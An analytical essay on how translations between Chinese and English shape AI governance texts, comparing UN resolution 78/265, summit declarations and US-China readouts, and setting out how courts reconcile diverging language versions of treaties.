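In the *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, CSET translation manager Ben Murphy gives translators a preferred English term, with alternatives and notes where needed. He often uses an organisation's own English name, and he labels some translations "tentative" where he found no official English. A single preferred translation works well for companies, chemicals and missiles, but it is less helpful for a word like *anquan*, whose English equivalent depends on the sentence.

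A group of American and Chinese experts tried to settle the meaning of AI terms by discussing them directly. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. According to Brookings (2025), the participants found early on that the lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they understood each other. At the first meeting of their terminology working group, they discussed a table of contents and agreed that experts would explain individual entries.

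The result was a set of parallel glossaries, with each side writing its own definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) both begin with weapons, which reflects the dialogue's military focus. The sides chose later terms by exchanging proposals. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), at a February 2025 meeting in Munich they proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine. Neither side published its reasons for leaving the other 11 undefined at that meeting, so it is unclear whether they disagreed or ran out of time.

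The experts wrote separate definitions, so they didn't have to resolve disagreements. They published no list of contested entries, so a reader has to compare the glossaries to find the differences. For example, the American experts define loss of control as a situation in which humans can't direct or oversee an AI system, while CISS found no established Chinese definition.

The American glossary helps with some of the policy adjectives. It defines controllability as the ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decisions and output, which excludes the Chinese sense of controlling supply. It includes "trustworthy AI", but describes a testable definition as still "a work in progress". It has no entry for "safety" or "security", though its entry on reliability, which comes from the US Defense Department's principles for AI, uses both words without defining them.

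Brookings states that none of the glossary's definitions is authoritative and that official policy will supersede them. There is no public sign that either government has adopted the definitions. The two presidents agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). By then, participants in the unofficial dialogue had met 14 times, and each side had published three reports on terminology. In September, Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, wrote that the official talks had yet to take place and that the previous round was in May 2024.

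American and Chinese scientists have already produced one joint glossary, the National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008), which contains about 1,000 terms and drew on 20 years of joint discussions. The US National Academies are now working with a Chinese arms control group on a similar glossary for cybersecurity. The new glossary could help with *anquan* in network security, where the English equivalent is already fairly settled, but to define "AI safety", experts would need to agree on which dangers the term covers.

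## Whether translation changes what countries commit to

A poor translation can mislead a researcher without changing what any government has to do. The stronger claim, that translation changes what countries commit to, needs four premises:

1. The language versions of a text differ in meaning.
2. The difference remains when people read the surrounding text.
3. The text commits its parties to something.
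4. Someone relies on the version that differs.

The Chinese text of UN resolution 78/265 uses 可靠 ("reliable") where the English has "secure". This is a real difference, but the context mostly removes it. The official English version of China's Global AI Governance Initiative omits a clause on accepting other countries' jurisdiction, and readers can't recover it from the context. But because the Initiative consists of suggestions, foreign readers who miss the clause don't lose any rights, only information.

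### Paragraph 2 of resolution 78/265

In the UN resolution, the best candidate for a change in commitment is a difference in grammar in paragraph 2. In the English version, the General Assembly stresses "the need for the standard of" safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems "to promote, not hinder, digital transformation" and fair access to the systems' benefits. In the Chinese version, it stresses the need to formulate standards (制定标准) for such systems, so as to promote rather than hinder these things.

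In English, "the need for X to do Y" can mean either that an existing X should do Y or that an X is needed to do Y. A parent who stresses the need for the timetable to help pupils assumes that the school has a timetable and wants it to be a good one. A mayor who stresses the need for volunteers to clean the beach wants people to volunteer. The English of paragraph 2 probably has the first meaning, because it refers to "the standard" as if one existed, and because nobody would ask for a new standard just so that it wouldn't get in the way. The Chinese has the second meaning, that a standard is needed.

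Translators into the other UN languages also had to choose a meaning. The French version of the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Saisir les possibilités offertes par des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle* (2024), calls for standards much as the Chinese does. The Spanish version, the UN General Assembly's *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024), has no word for "standard" in this passage. The Arabic version appears to keep the more likely meaning of the English.

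| Language | Close translation of paragraph 2 | What the Assembly wants |
|---|---|---|
| English | the need for the standard of such systems to promote, not hinder | A standard that helps (probably) |
| Arabic | the standard of such systems must promote, not hinder | A standard that helps |
| Chinese | the need to formulate standards for such systems, to promote and not hinder | New standards |
| French (draft) | it is necessary to establish standards ensuring that systems are safe, secure and trustworthy | New standards |
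| Spanish | the need for safe and reliable systems to promote, not hinder | The systems themselves |

The French version makes it unlikely that Chinese officials quietly added a call for standards. The Chinese and French drafts both carry the dates 15 and 18 March 2024, so the translators were probably struggling with the same awkward sentence in the same few days. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 21 March.

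Paragraph 2 may matter more than any of the adjectives because it affects what governments are supposed to do. The adjectives describe the systems governments should promote, while "formulate standards" is a task, and anyone can check whether a government has done it.

Suppose a group of rich countries proposes that every AI program for reading X-rays must pass a certification costing $200,000, and a poorer country wants to use a free program that nobody has certified. The poorer country can cite the English text to object that a standard must not hinder access. The rich countries can cite the Chinese text to answer that the General Assembly asked for standards. The poorer country can still object under the Chinese text, in which promoting access is still the purpose. Paragraph 2 of the Spanish text doesn't mention standards.

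The rest of the resolution removes much of this difference. The English preamble refers to international cooperation to "formulate and use" standards, and paragraph 6 encourages states to develop standards for training and testing AI systems. An English reader therefore still learns that the Assembly wants standards, but the emphasis differs. The standards in the preamble should work across borders, and paragraph 6 applies "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. The Chinese text states the need for standards without either qualification, and does so in paragraph 2, well before paragraph 6.

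The resolution's legal weight is a bigger problem for the argument. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), in a survey of American practice in international law, explains that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules and starts no process for drafting a binding agreement. Paragraph 2 doesn't specify who should write the standards or by when, in any of the five languages. The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote, so no country is recorded as voting for it. The American ambassador said that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice", but paragraph 2 had at least three meanings across the five languages.

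No government is known to have relied on the Chinese wording, either. China published new guidelines for AI standards about three months after the resolution, but they replaced guidelines from 2020, so the idea evidently didn't come from the UN.

Governments sometimes rely on one language version of a UN text. The English version of Security Council resolution 242 of 1967 calls for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French has *des territoires occupés*, which most readers take to mean "from all the occupied territories". Israel has relied on the English and Arab governments on the French for more than half a century. Paragraph 2 could become important if governments rely on different language versions in a trade dispute over AI certification, but so far nobody has had a reason to argue over it.

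### The declarations from Bletchley and Paris

A Chinese version is better evidence of what China agreed to if the Chinese government wrote it, but the government did not write the Chinese versions of several of the best-known AI texts that China joined.

| Text | Who wrote the Chinese | Standing of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 (2024) | UN translators | Official UN version |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Various translators | No version agreed by the signatories |
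| Paris summit statement (2025) | Various translators, including news agencies | No version agreed by the signatories |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Chinese government | China's own account of a meeting |
| US–China AI dialogue (2026) | Chinese government | China's own account of a meeting |

The British hosts published the Bletchley Declaration in English, and 28 states and the EU endorsed it. Somebody posted one Chinese translation, *布莱切利宣言 The Bletchley Declaration*, as study notes on a blogging site for programmers. The translation's opening lines follow the English closely.

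The blogger, a programmer writing study notes, translates "human-centric" as 以人为中心, "taking people as the centre". President Xi's phrase 以人民为中心 adds the character 民, which puts "the people" as a political collective at the centre. A government translator would have thought hard about that difference, but the blogger probably didn't. The choice changes no country's commitments, because no government relies on these notes.

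The signatories agreed at Bletchley to identify AI risks and build policies based on them, including safety testing. But they also recognised, in the English text, that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. That qualification gives a government far more freedom than any translation of "safe" could.

The Paris statement of February 2025 came out in French and English. Its priorities include making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy", so a translator into Chinese has too few distinct adjectives to work with, as the UN's translators did. Chinese news reports usually give its title as 关于发展包容、可持续的人工智能造福人类与地球的声明, which has AI "benefiting humanity and the planet" where the English title has "for People and the Planet". The change from "people" to "humanity" is easy to defend, because "people" here presumably means everyone.

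China signed the Paris statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security. American officials were complaining at the time about too much regulation. The most serious disagreement over the text was therefore with two governments that had read it in English, and a better Chinese translation wouldn't have resolved it.

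### What the United States and China each published

When two leaders meet, their governments often publish separate accounts, called readouts, instead of a joint document. The two sides may have agreed on particular sentences in advance, but neither readout is a translation of the other, so there is no original to check if the wording differs.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The English versions of both readouts match closely. In Chinese, the word for "decision" (决定) comes at the end of the phrase, so it could technically be read as maintaining a decision that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. That reading is unlikely because there was no such decision to maintain.

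The Lima sentence also avoids the problem with "controllable" (可控), which can refer to control of supply, because it specifies that humans have control and what they control. It leaves the same gap in both languages. If an AI system reports an incoming attack and a president with six minutes to respond orders a strike, a human has made the decision, however little chance there was to check the report. Closing that gap would require adding a sentence about warning systems to both versions.

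Talks specifically about AI have produced less agreed text. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that a round held in Geneva in May 2024 ended without a joint statement or any specific cooperation project. When the U.S. and Chinese presidents agreed on a new dialogue in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman said that the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That statement is too general for translation to change its meaning much.

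The officials then met in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The two countries had already discussed AI in the Geneva round.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the most useful pair of texts. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' English accounts.

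| | White House, 25 September 2026 | Chinese government, 26 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two accounts are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he dislikes the usual name. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds human abilities. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government kept writing "AI", as did the state news agency Xinhua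 in *Urgent* (2026).

For now, anyone who knows about Trump's habit can see that both governments mean the same thing despite the different wording. But that understanding depends on news reports and a president's taste, and an official who takes over the channel in 2030 may have only the two texts. If a Chinese AI agent wiped an American hospital's records, that would clearly be an AI incident, but it is doubtful that it would be an "SI incident" in the researchers' sense, because the agent may be no more intelligent than an ordinary person.

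The date also differs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, repeats the White House's "by November", which would have allowed a meeting in October, while the Chinese account uses "in November". The difference doesn't seem to have caused a dispute, and as of 17 November the talks were still due.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls the new channel between the two governments a "safety channel" in the headline, as does CBS News, but neither government used "safety" in its sentence about the channel. The English word suggests accidents more than attacks, and a military planner might hope to hear about both through the channel. The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both because it can mean either "safety" or "security".

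The incident channel comes closer to a commitment than the declarations do, because a government either sends a warning or doesn't. The main obstacle is that both texts leave out the details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. Public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The negotiators could largely remove the problem with "SI" by agreeing on a bilingual list of examples, which they would need even if both sides had written "AI". They could start with the parallel glossaries from Brookings and CISS.

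### How courts read versions that differ

Lawyers have had rules for diverging translations for a long time. For treaties, the main one is Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. China is a party to the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though American officials accept many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 33, a court or tribunal proceeds roughly as follows:

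1. It establishes which versions are authentic. Versions that the parties authenticated have equal authority, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one of them prevails. Any other translation counts as authentic only if the treaty provides for this or the parties agree.
2. It presumes that the terms mean the same in each authentic version.
3. If the versions seem to differ, it applies the ordinary methods of interpretation, looking at wording, context and purpose and, if necessary, at how the parties drafted the treaty.
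4. If a difference remains and no version prevails, it adopts the meaning that "best reconciles the texts", in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

A small difference in wording between language versions can have large consequences. In 1999 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, until the court had decided Germany's case. Arizona executed him the same day. Whether the United States had broken international law depended partly on the court's Statute, which refers in English to provisional measures that "ought to be taken" and in French to measures that *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". In 2001 the judges applied the rule in Article 33 of the Vienna Convention and held that such orders are binding, because a court can't protect anyone's rights during a case if governments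 are free to ignore its orders.

In an older case, from 1924, the Permanent Court of International Justice had to interpret "public control" and *contrôle public* in the English and French texts of the British mandate for Palestine. The dispute was over a Greek businessman's concessions. The court held that if one of two equally authoritative versions seems wider than the other, it should adopt the narrower meaning that fits both.

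If resolution 78/265 were a treaty, that approach would work quite well for paragraph 2. The English and Arabic texts require that AI standards promote digital transformation, while the Chinese and French texts call for standards that promote it. Under all four, AI standards should help digital transformation and access. A cautious tribunal would probably adopt only that shared meaning and find no separate duty to write new standards. The Spanish text would be harder to reconcile with the others.

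The EU's Court of Justice uses a similar method, but far more often, because EU laws have many language versions. *Stauder* (1969) concerned cheap butter for people on welfare. The German version of a Commission decision required a coupon with the buyer's name, while the French version required only an individualised coupon. A German recipient objected to revealing his name to the shopkeeper. The court chose the less burdensome reading because it was enough to stop other people from buying the butter.

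In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice held that interpreting EU law involves comparing the language versions, and that even when they all agree, a term may have its own meaning in EU law. Each provision has to be read in its context and in light of the law's aims. Comparing every version would be a heavy burden for a small national court, and in *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021) the Court accepted that national courts of last instance needn't do so. They must still take account of divergences they know about, particularly those that a party has pointed out and that have been verified.

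A court would compare the language versions of the AI Act, which is reassuring for someone who relies on only one. A company that misreads *Contrôle humain*, the French title of Article 14, therefore can't insist on its reading. But it might have to pay a lawyer to find that out, and it could lose the case after following its own language version in good faith.

### Why AI declarations fall outside the rules

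Article 33 applies to treaties, which are written agreements that states conclude under international law. The governments at Bletchley and Paris didn't intend to create treaty obligations, so they didn't designate authentic languages for their texts. The EU's method doesn't apply either, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law, and a summit declaration isn't EU law even when the EU endorses it. The same goes for the readouts from Lima and Washington.

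General Assembly resolutions are the closest to an exception, since they have official versions in six languages. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice said that the rules on interpreting treaties could offer guidance for Security Council resolutions, though it noted that the two kinds of text differ. A lawyer could argue that those rules should also guide the reading of General Assembly resolutions, and then use them to reconcile the versions of paragraph 2. This would make the recommendation more accurate, but it would still be a recommendation, and no court would enforce it.

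The best-known binding agreement on AI is the Council of Europe's convention, adopted in May 2024. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* describes it as the first binding international agreement regulating AI. It doesn't show whether translating Chinese terms changes what countries commit to, because China did not help negotiate it and its authentic languages are English and French.

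The agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, which had its signing ceremony in July 2026, is a more likely test of whether translation changes commitments. Founding agreements of international organisations are normally treaties. If the Chinese text is authentic, words such as anquan and kekong (可控) may gain legal weight, and Article 33 would matter in disputes over their meaning. A clause making one language prevail would settle many of those disputes in advance.

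### Whether ambiguity hides disagreement or makes agreement possible

Some analysts think shared words conceal disagreement. Guo and Zhang's "structural incommensurability" is a strong version of this view. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* makes a more modest case about the May 2026 summit, where the two governments agreed on "strategic stability" but defined it differently. In describing the economic results, the White House named rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers buy largely from China, while China's main readout used broader language about trade.

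On this view, a vague agreement is dangerous because each side bases its plans on what it thinks the other has promised. For example, if American officials expect a call on the incident channel about any serious failure, but Chinese officials would call only about a threat to many lives, the Americans will take silence to mean that all is well even though a serious failure may have occurred.

Many diplomats see vagueness as a tool, often called constructive ambiguity. The United States and China used it when they established diplomatic relations in 1979. The American government stated in English that it "acknowledges the Chinese position" that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses 承认, which can mean "acknowledge" but more often means "recognise". Warren Christopher, then deputy secretary of state, told the Senate that the English word was the one that counted for the United States.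 The difference was in the document's most important sentence, yet diplomatic relations have lasted for over 45 years.

The 1979 communiqué is a good argument for deliberate ambiguity, but most of the AI cases aren't deliberate. Constructive ambiguity works when negotiators know where they disagree and choose to leave the disagreement unresolved. Paragraph 2 of resolution 78/265 contains a request for new standards in Chinese but not in English, and nobody seems to have planned this difference. An accidental difference doesn't help delegates reach agreement, because they don't know it exists, though it may do no harm.

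A third view, more convincing for most of these texts, is that the pledges are too vague for translation to change them much. One test is to ask what a government would do differently under each version. If a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration reads "safe" as "secure", it still has to identify risks and make policies, and it still decides which risks and which policies.

The history of "safe, secure and trustworthy" supports this view. The phrase in the UN resolution comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the American government. The General Assembly adopted the phrase without that duty. When President Trump revoked the order, the resolution's wording did not change. These changes all happened in English, and they affected what companies had to do far more than the choice between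 安全 and 可靠 did. Similarly, in the trade dispute over "secure and controllable" technology, foreign companies focused their objections on the requirements rather than the wording.

The view is weaker when a vague text contains a specific task. In the Global Digital Compact, governments promise collaboration between online safety institutions, which the Chinese text turns into cybersecurity agencies. The promise isn't binding, but governments may well hold meetings anyway, and the translation could then affect who attends.
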